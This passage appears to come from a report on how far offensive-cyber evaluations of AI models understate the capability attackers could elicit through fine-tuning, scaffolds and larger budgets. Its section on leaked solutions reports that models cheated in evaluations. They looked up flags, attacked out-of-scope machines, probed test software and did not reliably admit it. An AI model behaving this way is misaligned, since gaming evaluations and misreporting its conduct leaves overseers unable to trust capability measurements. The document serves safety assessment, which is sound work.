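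Training did more than reduce the number of attempts the models needed. On NYU CTF Bench, the Cyber-Zero version of the 14B model solved 7.7% of tasks with one attempt, while the original solved 3.0% with two. The trained model stayed ahead at up to five attempts. On CyberGym, Li and colleagues' trained 35B model solved far more tasks than the original, but it submitted more than one answer in only 3.5% of a sample of tasks, compared with 24.5% for the original.

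None of Li and colleagues' three models reached either of the two highest levels of ExploitBench. In a separate experiment, they trained a 125-billion-parameter model on exploit tasks. It then demonstrated 19% of ExploitBench's intermediate abilities, up from 13%, but it never achieved full control of a target either. The training therefore made models much better at triggering known flaws, but they still could not complete an attack on these targets.

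### Prior training as an explanation

The most obvious difference between these projects and OpenAI's is the starting model. Li and colleagues' results fit the idea that models that already have good agent skills have less to gain from further training. On CyberGym, the weakest starting model gained 41.5 percentage points, the middle one 21.0 and the strongest 8.7.

The ceiling effect doesn't explain this pattern, because the gains still shrink when measured in odds, with odds ratios of 9.7, 2.4 and 1.4. The three models started 45 points apart and finished within about 13. Training seems to have mostly supplied skills that the strongest model already had. But that model was also from a newer generation, and the three differ in size and design, so prior training is not the only possible cause.

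But prior training as an agent doesn't always help. Cyber-Zero also trained two models that other researchers had specialised in fixing software bugs. The smaller one initially solved none of the 323 tasks, apparently because it had lost the ability to follow other kinds of instructions. The larger one solved 12.7%, about half as many as a comparable general model. After Cyber-Zero's training, these two models improved the most, by 16.7 and 13.6 percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from repairing damage done by the earlier training.

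Li and colleagues report a similar result for two models that others had trained from the same starting model. The starting model scored 19.7% on NYU CTF Bench, and the trained models scored 4.8% and 23.4%. A disappointing score after training may therefore mean only that the training was bad.

Some of the gains may also come from learning to use a particular scaffold. Both projects by Zhuo and colleagues produced training runs in EnIGMA's format and then tested the models in an updated version of EnIGMA. An attacker can do the same, so this counts as elicitation, but the gain could be smaller in a different scaffold.

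### Teachers and overlapping tasks

The teacher's quality is another candidate. DeepSeek-V3, the teacher for Cyber-Zero and one of two teachers for CTF-Dojo, solved 30.3% of the 323 tasks, while the students solved 13.3% to 22.0% before training. After training, the best students solved 31.9% and 33.4%, about as many as the teacher.

OpenAI also had a strong teacher, the precursor of o3, but still gained little from imitation, so a strong teacher is not enough. Li and colleagues found that the quality of the teacher was not the only thing that determined how well its runs trained smaller models. Smaller models had difficulty learning from the strongest models' very concise reasoning. The precursor of o3 may have been a poor match for gpt-oss, or not far enough ahead of it, but we can't tell which from OpenAI's results.

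Overlap between training and test tasks could have inflated some gains, though three of the projects took clear steps to prevent this. OpenAI held out the professional CTFs, CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that also appeared in the tests, and Cyber-Zero excluded every competition that its tests drew on. Cyber-Zero's gains of 9 to 11 points are therefore hard to attribute to overlap.

It is less clear whether Feyospace-v1's training data overlaps with its test tasks. Li and colleagues describe removing projects that appear in public benchmarks from the ordinary programming data and screening the Linux tasks for signs of memorisation. They describe no check against the test tasks for their 69,854 environments based on public vulnerability records or their 9,312 CTF environments, the two sources most similar to CyberGym and the CTF tests. CyberGym uses known flaws in public software, so some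 of them could be in the training data.

Overlap might explain part of the 41.5-point gain. The CTF gains of 6.7 to 13.0 points are close to those of the earlier projects, so overlap is less likely to explain most of them. Anyone with the training data could settle the question by removing every flaw and challenge that appears in the tests and retraining.

### Differences in measurement

The projects also allowed different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's scores allowed 12 per task, while Zhuo and colleagues' main scores allowed one. Training can make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves occasionally, which raises the single-attempt score much more than the 12-attempt score. Wei and colleagues' longer self-training was an extreme case of this.

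OpenAI had used its easy CTFs for training, so its final test included only harder ones, where improvements are harder to achieve. Cyber-Zero's gains, for example, were generally smaller on Cybench than on the easier InterCode. Testing only on harder CTFs was sensible for judging a dangerous attacker, but it makes OpenAI's gain look small compared with the others.

The size of a test limits how small a gain it can detect. Li and colleagues' strongest model improved from 54.5% to 63.2% on 1,507 tasks. The standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the improvement is clear. With 40 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the same improvement would be indistinguishable from chance. Extra attempts at the same tasks would remove only part of that error. OpenAI's "within error" result may therefore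 be compatible with a gain like the one Li and colleagues found.

Differences in prior training and measurement seem to best explain the contrast. A model that had already learned to work as an agent had less to gain, and a hard test that allowed many attempts would have hidden some of its gain. Better data may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues used hundreds of times as many examples as CTF-Dojo and included flaws in real software.

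### What a null result supports

In mid-2025, a skilled OpenAI team with a large computing budget, 264 CTFs and a simple scaffold could not clearly improve gpt-oss on professional CTFs through training. A less skilled attacker with the same resources would probably also have struggled, but this null result does not show that gpt-oss had reached its limit.

The 0% on the ranges is even weaker evidence about the effect of training, because a model that fails both before and after training may have learned nothing or may have got further without finishing. The result is better evidence of absolute ability, because Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five ranges.

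A tester can make a null result more informative by showing that the training method works on another model. OpenAI could, for example, have applied its cyber training to Qwen3-32B, which gained about 10 points when trained on CTF-Dojo's data. If Qwen3-32B had improved while gpt-oss had not, prior training would have been a convincing explanation. If neither had improved, the data or the method would have been the likelier cause. The biology result is only a weak check on the method because it depended mostly on refusals and browsing.

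The tester can also vary the amount of training data. CTF-Dojo's largest model improved almost in proportion to the number of runs it was trained on, from zero to all 486, and showed no sign of levelling off. Its 9.9-point gain is therefore a lower bound on what more data of the same kind would achieve. A null result is stronger evidence if performance has already levelled off after several increases in data.

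A null result also becomes less informative with time, because teacher models, data and scaffolds keep improving and nobody can withdraw gpt-oss. Li and colleagues plan to publish their training runs, which may save a later team much of the work of producing them. Training gpt-oss on data from 2026 would show how well OpenAI's estimate has held up.

The estimated upper limit also depends on the assumed adversary. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded organisations with more resources than its adversary. Such a company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. A novice could download them without paying for the training, so a limit based on the novice's own budget would be far too low.

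### Who can train a capable model

Only the developer, customers it allows to fine-tune, and anyone who has stolen the weights can train a closed model. Everyone else starts from the best open-weight model. AISI estimates that these models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, which suggests that many more people can start training a model of a given ability about that long after a closed model reaches it.

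The lag has narrowed. For most of 2025, it was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests. AISI ran the open-weight models without special elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Further training could shorten the lag. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, training would have to multiply an open-weight model's time horizon by 1.8 to make up four months, and by 2.8 to make up seven. The published training projects report success rates, not time horizons, so it's unclear whether training could achieve this.

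A small team is unlikely to reach the upper limit by training a small model. Li and colleagues' best model scored 63.2% on CyberGym. Three open-weight models that they had not trained scored higher in the same scaffold: DeepSeek-V4 Flash (70.7%), GLM-5.3 (80.6%) and Kimi K3 (82.9%). An attacker who can run one of these models would do better to download it than to train a small one. It would be more worrying if somebody further trained one of the largest open-weight models, though that takes much more computing power.

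Published costs give only a rough idea of who could afford this. Li and colleagues spent about $36,000 in an early phase, 93% of it on running and filtering the teacher models. That figure excludes the later training. RAND's skilled team, with up to $1 million, could easily cover the early costs, and OpenAI's assumed adversary had at least that much for computing alone.

The size of the lag also depends on the test. Kimi K3 scored 82.9% on CyberGym, almost the same as the 83.1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, although the scaffolds differed. But in July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly examined Kimi K3 on tests that included ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in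 cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Open-weight models may thus be close to the frontier at triggering known flaws and still far behind at turning them into working attacks. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

Some developers now try to limit the abilities that others can build on. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, before publishing its weights. A low score on the released model would not show whether this worked, because the ability might only be suppressed, and a modest amount of training might then restore it. If the model never learned the skill or has truly lost it, an attacker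 would have to teach it. Moonshot could test this as OpenAI did, by trying to train the ability back before release and publishing the data, the budget and the scores.

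## Whether scaffolding gains shrink as models grow stronger

When researchers trained three open-weight models on the same security data, the strongest one gained the least. Gains from scaffolding may shrink in the same way, because a strong model can plan, keep notes and recover from errors without software that makes it do so. If so, a developer's choice of scaffold matters less with each generation of models, and one source of the elicitation gap is slowly disappearing.

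### The claim and a clean test of it

Take a fixed set of scaffolds, a fixed budget and a fixed set of tasks, and run a model in every scaffold. The spread is the difference between its best and worst scores:

spread = highest score − lowest score

The claim is that this spread narrows with each model generation. A clean test would run several successive models from one developer on tasks where none of them scores near 0% or 100%.

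The spread among the testers' scaffolds could fall to zero while the elicitation gap stayed large, because an attacker can use other scaffolds and buy more tokens.

Scaffolding gains can grow as models improve. Project Naptime's scaffold greatly helped GPT-4 Turbo but hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perhaps the gains first grow, as models learn to use tools, and then shrink, as models stop needing help. In that case, the claim that gains shrink as models grow stronger could be true of the newest models even though it was false in 2024.

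### Four models searching the same code

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran four models on a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. They used DeepSec, an open-source scanner that picks out suspicious files and has an agent review them, and changed only the instructions and information the agent received.

The minimal prompt only asked for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added a table of vulnerability types, a severity scale and advice on avoiding false alarms. Six further set-ups combined the engineered prompt with information about the code. Galea Curmi and Wilde chose one of these six in advance as their main comparison. That set-up included a map, built with the analysis tool CodeQL, of how the program's functions call one another and where outside data flows.

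The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, over two runs:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and CodeQL map | Range over all eight set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 13.0–25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-tier) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 30.5–71.5 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, cheap) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 67.0–91.5 |
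| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 77.5–91.0 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's headline result compares the minimal prompt with the CodeQL set-up, weighting the flaws by severity. With CodeQL, the weighted score rose by 46.5 points for Gemma, 42.5 for GLM, 50.5 for Composer and 6 for GPT-5.5. The three weaker models gained about the same amount, and GPT-5.5 gained much less. As percentages, the gains were 86%, 36%, 20% and 2%, but the first three fall mainly because the stronger models started from higher scores.

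The ceiling effect doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result. In another part of the study, 24 combinations of model and agent software found 265 different flaws in this code. GPT-5.5 found about 80 per run, so there were many more to find.

The range over all eight set-ups is closer to the spread in the claim. It is widest for GLM, at 41 flaws, followed by Composer at 24.5, GPT-5.5 at 13.5 and Gemma at 12.5. Gemma, the weakest model, and GPT-5.5, the strongest, have about the same spread, which fits the idea that the spread first widens and then narrows as models grow stronger. Relative to their scores, though, Gemma's spread is much larger than GPT-5.5's.

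The engineered prompt more than doubled the number of flaws GLM found, but adding the CodeQL map removed most of that gain. GLM's runs cost about $71 with the engineered prompt alone, compared with $13 with the minimal prompt and $24 once the map was added. The engineered prompt may therefore have helped partly by getting the model to work longer.

GPT-5.5's flat result also depends on the choice of map. A similar map built with a different tool raised its yield to 91 flaws, 14% more than with the minimal prompt. But that map was the best of seven alternatives, and the gain could be due to chance, since a model's yield with the minimal prompt could differ by a third between two runs.

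Even the CodeQL map helped GPT-5.5, whose share of false reports fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. Fewer false reports would help an attacker who has to check every finding, but a count of confirmed flaws doesn't show this improvement. GLM's share of false reports rose from 13.3% to 29.4%.

Because the four models come from different companies and ran in three different agent programs, the study compares stronger models with weaker ones rather than successive generations. In a small follow-up on 21 files from CyberGym, the map helped each model find one or two more known flaws. The odds ratios were 1.33 for Gemma, 1.48 for GLM, 2.24 for Composer and 1.25 for GPT-5.5. They show no trend, but 21 files are too few to reveal one.

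### Other cyber comparisons

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, with limits averaging about $2 per task. Two were general coding agents, and two, including EnIGMA, were built for CTFs. All four had similar success rates.

GPT-4.1 is much weaker than current models, so this result does not fit the idea that weak models depend heavily on their scaffold. But even the best of the four scaffolds solved only about 10% of the tasks, and differences between scaffolds are hard to see when every score is that close to zero.

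*CyberGym-E2E* compares two scaffolds running a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had up to $10 and 90 minutes per task to find, trigger and repair a flaw. The model succeeded at 10.6% of the tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, a general coding scaffold. When the testers supplied an input that triggered the flaw, leaving only the repair, the scores were 77.4% and 68.9%.

The scaffold made a bigger difference to the repair than to the whole job in percentage points (8.5 versus 5.2), but a smaller difference in odds ratios (1.5 versus 2.1). These four scores can therefore support either answer to whether scaffolds matter less where a model is already good, depending on the measure used.

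The same problem arises when the study gives two models one extra attempt at the tasks they failed, along with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%. The stronger model gained more in percentage points (7.1 compared with 4.8), but its odds of success rose by a smaller factor (1.35 compared with 1.54). Also, only Sonnet had a cost limit in this comparison.

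Penetration testers' experience suggests more clearly that the gains shrink. Happe and Cito (2026) write in *Cochise* that complex early scaffolds gradually gave way to simpler ones as models became more capable. Their scaffold has 630 lines of code, compared with about 9,100 in the core of CAI, the scaffold that did well in Palisade's competitions. They ran it five times each with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated Windows network with three domains (separately administered parts). Both models took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs.

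This history shows which scaffolds researchers chose to build, which is weaker evidence than a measured spread between scaffolds. Happe and Cito do not report running the older, complex scaffolds with the new models, and that combination might have done better still. Some structure also still mattered. In pilot runs, an even simpler scaffold called mini-SWE-agent completed the initial break-in but did not go on to a multi-stage compromise. Happe and Cito add that small models still benefit from more structure, and that this network is now too easy to measure much further progress.

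### Evidence from software tasks

Researchers have compared many more combinations of models and scaffolds on ordinary software tasks. These results are only indirect evidence about hacking, but some of them cover successive models run in the same scaffolds.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a fault in a software project. Across three scaffolds each, scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.2% to 77.6% in a single row covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The spread seems to have shrunk from 15.6 points to 4.4.

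Both cases use the same test, but the 73.2% is Opus 4's score and the other two scores are Opus 4.5's. The scaffolds also differ, although two are versions of SWE-agent. Opus 4.5's two scores are only 0.8 points apart, and the spread is 4.1 points if Anthropic's result with its own scaffold is included.

The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, show how much the version matters. They range from 33.6% to 53.6%, but the lowest is for the June 2024 version, while the others appear to be for the October version. Without the June score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, and this 4.6-point spread is hardly wider than Opus 4.5's.

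A fairer comparison uses two scaffolds that appear with several models. The survey's figures allow this for one pair on SWE-bench Verified and another on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Test and pair of scaffolds | Model | Scores | Spread in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8%, 63.2% | 10.4 | 1.54 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9%, 72.4% | 7.5 | 1.42 |
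| The same | Claude Opus 4 | 67.6%, 73.2% | 5.6 | 1.31 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: Terminus 2 and Codex | GPT-5 | 35.2%, 49.6% | 14.4 | 1.81 |
| The same | GPT-5.2 | 54.0%, 62.9% | 8.9 | 1.44 |

Both pairs support the claim. The spread narrows in odds as well as in percentage points, so the ceiling effect does not fully explain the narrowing. But the evidence is thin. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 belong to the same generation, and the reasoning settings may differ between entries. If we treat all the runs as independent, the narrowing in each pair is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

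The result changes when the comparison includes every scaffold that people tried on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5's scores range from 33.9% to 49.6%, the newer Claude Opus 4.6's from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 59.4% to 80.2%. The odds ratios between each model's highest and lowest scores are 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8, so the spread has, if anything, grown. Among the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median spread is 13.6 points.

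Teams chose which combinations to submit, and a model with more entries tends to have a wider range of scores by chance. Even so, these scores suggest that the claim could be true and still give little reassurance, because older scaffolds may start to produce similar results while people keep building new ones that get more out of the latest models. The elicitation gap depends on the best scaffold an attacker can get, which may be one of the new ones.

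### Current models in the same four scaffolds

A more controlled study of recent models gives the claim mixed support. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in the same four scaffolds on three sets of tasks. These are the results for 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | Lowest score (scaffold) | Highest score (scaffold) | Spread in points | Odds ratio |
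|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% (OpenHands) | 60.3% (PI) | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (PI) | 57.1% (OpenHands) | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31.7% (PI) | 42.9% (DeepSeek's) | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% (OpenHands and PI) | 28.6% (openJiuwen) | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% (OpenHands) | 9.5% (DeepSeek's) | 6.3 | 3.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest spread in points because it solves almost nothing, yet its odds ratio is among the largest. Claude Opus 5, the second-strongest model, has nearly the same odds ratio as the two weakest. The best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra was the worst for Claude, so testers can't assume that a scaffold that suits one strong model will suit the others.

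Some of these spreads may be due to chance, because each task counts only once. If four equally good scaffolds each had a 50% chance of solving each task, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 13 points on average. GPT-6 Astra's 11-point spread may therefore be due to chance, but Claude's 27-point spread is hard to explain this way.

The results fit the claim better on a second set of tasks, which covered general terminal use. The spread was 5.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 7.2 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 9.4 to 13.9 for the three weaker models. Li and colleagues also cite Harness-Bench, an earlier study that found weaker models were more sensitive to their scaffold.

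The run records show that small scaffold details can matter to a capable model. PI does not stop a command that never finishes unless the model sets a time limit, and 34 runs got stuck this way. GPT-6 Astra set time limits on more than half of its commands and did well in PI. Kimi K3 often sent incomplete editing commands, and OpenHands ended the run when the model repeated them. An attacker who noticed either problem could probably fix it by changing a setting, so a wide spread between scaffolds doesn't mean that a strong model needs an elaborate one.

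Developers often test models in their own scaffolds, as OpenAI did with Codex for Astra's most demanding cyber tests. With GPT-6 Astra on these three sets of software tasks, Codex scored 2.2 to 4.8 points below the best of the four scaffolds. Choosing the best scaffold after seeing the scores exaggerates this gap. If the same holds for cyber tasks, swapping Codex for another ready-made scaffold would add only a few points to Astra's published scores.

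### Equal scores, different tasks and costs

Scaffolds with the same score can solve different tasks. Wang and colleagues found that their four agents together solved 18.4% of the CyberGym tasks, nearly double the best single result. The total would have been about 10% if every agent had solved the same tasks, and about 34% if their successes had been independent. An attacker who can run all four therefore gains 8 or 9 percentage points over running one, even though their individual scores are almost the same.

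Running one agent four times might have given some of the same gain, and the same doubt applies to the combined-scaffold study. The evidence differs by task. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that failed a task once mostly failed it again unless they received feedback. But in Galea Curmi and Wilde's open-ended search, a single run found on average only 68–91% of the flaws that the same combination of model and software found in two runs. Comparing the four agents with four runs of the best one would show how much of the gain comes from using different agents.

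Costs can also differ when scores are similar. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. A fixed budget could cover four attempts in PI for every one in DeepSeek's scaffold. The Scaffold Effect, cited by Li and colleagues, found that changing the scaffold altered pass rates only slightly but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Comparing scaffolds at the testers' budget could therefore miss most of the benefit that an efficient scaffold gives an attacker with less money.

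### From scaffold design to compute

Most of these comparisons use scaffolds that anyone can download. A narrow spread among them suggests that the choice of scaffold matters little within that group, but it doesn't show how much months of engineering could add. The purpose-built FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of 40 flaws, while Claude Code found 26. That is an odds ratio of 4.8, larger than any in the tables above.

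Testers can reduce this problem by trying several strong scaffolds and publishing the best result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* does this for attacks on real software and hardware. The best score is closer than an arbitrary scaffold's score to what a skilled attacker would get, though picking the best result also introduces some selection error.

Even if scaffold design matters less for stronger models, an elicitation gap may remain because evaluations give them too little compute. AISI found that the newest models gain the most from larger token budgets, and *CyberGym-E2E* shows a similar pattern with spending limits. Removing the $10 limit raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 19.2% to 34.1% and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, from 37.9% to 62.6%. The newer model gained more percentage points (24.7 compared with 14.9), and its odds of success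 rose by a larger factor (2.7 compared with 2.2). The comparison is rough because the study tested Opus 4.6 on a larger set of tasks than Opus 4.5.

Reasoning settings can have a large effect too. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, in the same scaffold. That difference was much bigger than the one the study found among four scaffolds with GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only slightly from its thinking mode.

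If the gap now depends less on scaffold design and more on budget, money can increasingly substitute for skill in building scaffolds. Compared with 2024, a developer who tests with a simple scaffold and a tight budget may then understate a model's capabilities less because of the scaffold but more because of the budget.

The effects of design and budget overlap, however. OpenHands did worse than Claude Code on CyberGym-E2E partly because it spent its money faster, often reading whole files where Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. A larger budget would probably have narrowed the difference.

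### The jump on Zero Energy

Newer models did much better on AISI's Zero Energy range, but the results don't show the effect of elicitation. The design of this simulated network went through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's control, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on every run.

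Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the models. If Sol also had 12 independent attempts and failed them all, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 22%. The corresponding lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, is 78%. If AISI used the same scaffold and budget for both, the difference comes from the models. To find out how much Sol would have gained from better elicitation, AISI would also need Sol's score in a stronger set-up.

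Sol may have been closer to success than its score suggests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, AISI's earlier and easier range. Small improvements at each step also greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. An agent with an independent 90% chance of completing each step of a 30-step attack would finish about 4% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish about 21% of the time, and at 99%, about 74%. A scaffold that prevented Sol's most common mistakes might therefore have turned some of its failures into successes.

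On the other hand, Sol may have lacked one skill that the attack required, such as finding a new kind of weakness, in which case a better scaffold might not have helped. Irregular's results give this some support, because Sol's success rates on real systems stayed low even with the best scaffold it tried. Irregular also reports that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most severe flaws that Sol found, so an alarming result from a new model can reflect an ability that an older one already had.

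Zero Energy can't show whether scaffolds matter less for GPT-6 Astra, because the model already succeeds every time. Some of Irregular's shorter tasks have the same problem. Irregular reports that Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so a better scaffold could still make a visible difference.

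AISI could learn more about Sol by rerunning it on Zero Energy with a purpose-built scaffold and a much larger budget, and recording how far each attempt got. If Sol succeeded even occasionally, a skilled team could have had this ability one model earlier than the published results suggested. If it still stopped at the same point every time, the original result would look like a fair assessment.

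## Combining the evidence into a stated range

Sweeps, re-tests and training experiments estimate how far an attacker could exceed a published score. An assessor has to check the published score before adding these gains, because some errors make it too high.

### Leaked solutions and forbidden shortcuts

Leaked solutions are the best-known problem with old CTFs. In one run by Lee and colleagues, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer from it.

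The amount that leaks add to a score is harder to estimate. When Lee and colleagues told their agent not to use prior knowledge, its successes fell 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts. That drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. In the same instruction, they also told the agent to rely only on its own reasoning, which may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

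The AI centre at NIST searched its old test logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench succeeded because the model found the flag or a walkthrough online. On an internal test of known software flaws, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because the model crashed the server without using the intended flaw. They recommend closing such loopholes, stating the rules clearly and reviewing the logs.

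In July 2026 the UK's AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the testing software for answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs.

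These figures count attempts to cheat, so an assessor shouldn't subtract 14 points from GPT-5.4's score. AISI reviews the logs by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for this review, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

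When testers find that a model took a shortcut, they have to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that this decision determined the result. The model's time horizon at 50% success was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. Counting a shortcut as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Closing the shortcut and running the task again is a better solution.

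### Where the flags come from

The most detailed evidence on CTFs comes from Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four benchmarks. They then used language models to determine from the logs how the agents had obtained 1,056 flags. People settled the cases where a flag first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

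The agents obtained 72.9% of the flags by visibly carrying out an attack and another 10.9% by working out the answer in their reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had no support in the logs. In 151 of these cases the test environment exposed the flag, while only 17 involved a remembered or looked-up solution. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench.

Milner and colleagues' 31.0% for Cybench is compatible with Hamin and Edelman's 0.3% because it is a share of successful runs rather than all runs, and it counts exposed flags as well as cheating. Faults in Milner and colleagues' set-up also seem to have encouraged some shortcuts. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target machine, so it found a published solution and copied the flag.

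Counting only flags obtained through a visible attack lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. That correction is too large for most purposes because it also rejects answers the model worked out correctly. Removing only the unsupported flags would lower the overall success rate by about 12 points, from about 76%.

These shares are approximate. Security researchers who checked 92 of the runs agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine, and with 86.7% of the verdicts that the log showed no real attack. The correction varied much more between benchmarks than between models, so an assessor should use a correction from the same benchmark if possible.

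### Hints and missing defenders

Hints can greatly raise a score. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical known flaws when it had their published descriptions, and 7% without them. Whether the 87% is too high depends on whether the attacker would have such descriptions, which are available for known, unrepaired flaws but not for new ones.

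A test can also give a hint by accident. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that another model had left on the target system. Testers who do not reset the system between runs may credit the later model with the earlier one's work.

Some ranges, such as AISI's, have no defenders, which is a different kind of problem. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps. Only 0.95³², or about 19%, of the attacks that succeed on an undefended range would then succeed. The range score would still correctly measure what the agent did on the range, but it would be a poor estimate of the agent's success against a defended company.

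### Performance on the test and danger in the world

An assessor should ask separately whether a score understates what an attacker could achieve on the test and whether the test overstates real-world danger, because both can be true.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides a risk assessment into identifying a possible harm, estimating how often it will happen and estimating how bad it will be. A capability test identifies a harm and provides part of the frequency estimate. The rest depends on whether criminals adopt the technology, which is more likely if it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection.

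Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Language models write phishing messages well, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that writing the messages was never what limited criminals, but acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures. Evidence from 2023 is also of little use for judging agents that can break into networks unaided.

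All of this is consistent with an elicitation gap. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that a benchmark's scaffold is only one possible set-up and that attackers may build better ones. The estimate of test performance should stay separate from the estimate of performance against defended targets, because subtracting ten points from the first to account for missing defenders would produce a number that measures neither.

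### Why published gains look too large

As with re-tests, researchers are more likely to publish a new scaffold when it outperforms existing ones. The average published gain therefore overstates the gain from a typical scaffold, even if every paper is accurate.

Suppose 100 teams each build a scaffold. The average true gain is 4 percentage points, and the measured gains are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. If teams publish only when they measure a gain of at least 10 points, about 27 will publish, and their average measured gain will be about 16 points. A reader who added 16 points to every published score would be adding four times the average true gain.

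The joint government exercise by Seah and colleagues is a useful counterweight because most of the changes it reports made little difference. The only clear effect in their statistical analysis was that making one model's output more random lowered its score. But they tested only two openly released models and a few variations, so their results can't show how much the best scaffolds help the newest models.

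Teams would reduce the bias if they registered the model, tasks, budget and planned comparisons before starting and published every result, including null ones. Someone could also re-test 20 randomly chosen published assessments with the same effort on each, instead of picking those that already look weak. Testing each winning scaffold on held-out tasks would also help.

Selective reporting can also bias estimates downwards. Companies that sell hacking agents may keep their best scaffolds secret, and states have even more reason to. The average published gain can therefore overstate what a typical scaffold adds while understating what a well-funded attacker's best scaffold adds.

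### What a run of failures rules out

When a model fails a task every time, testers can still calculate how high its true success rate might be. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

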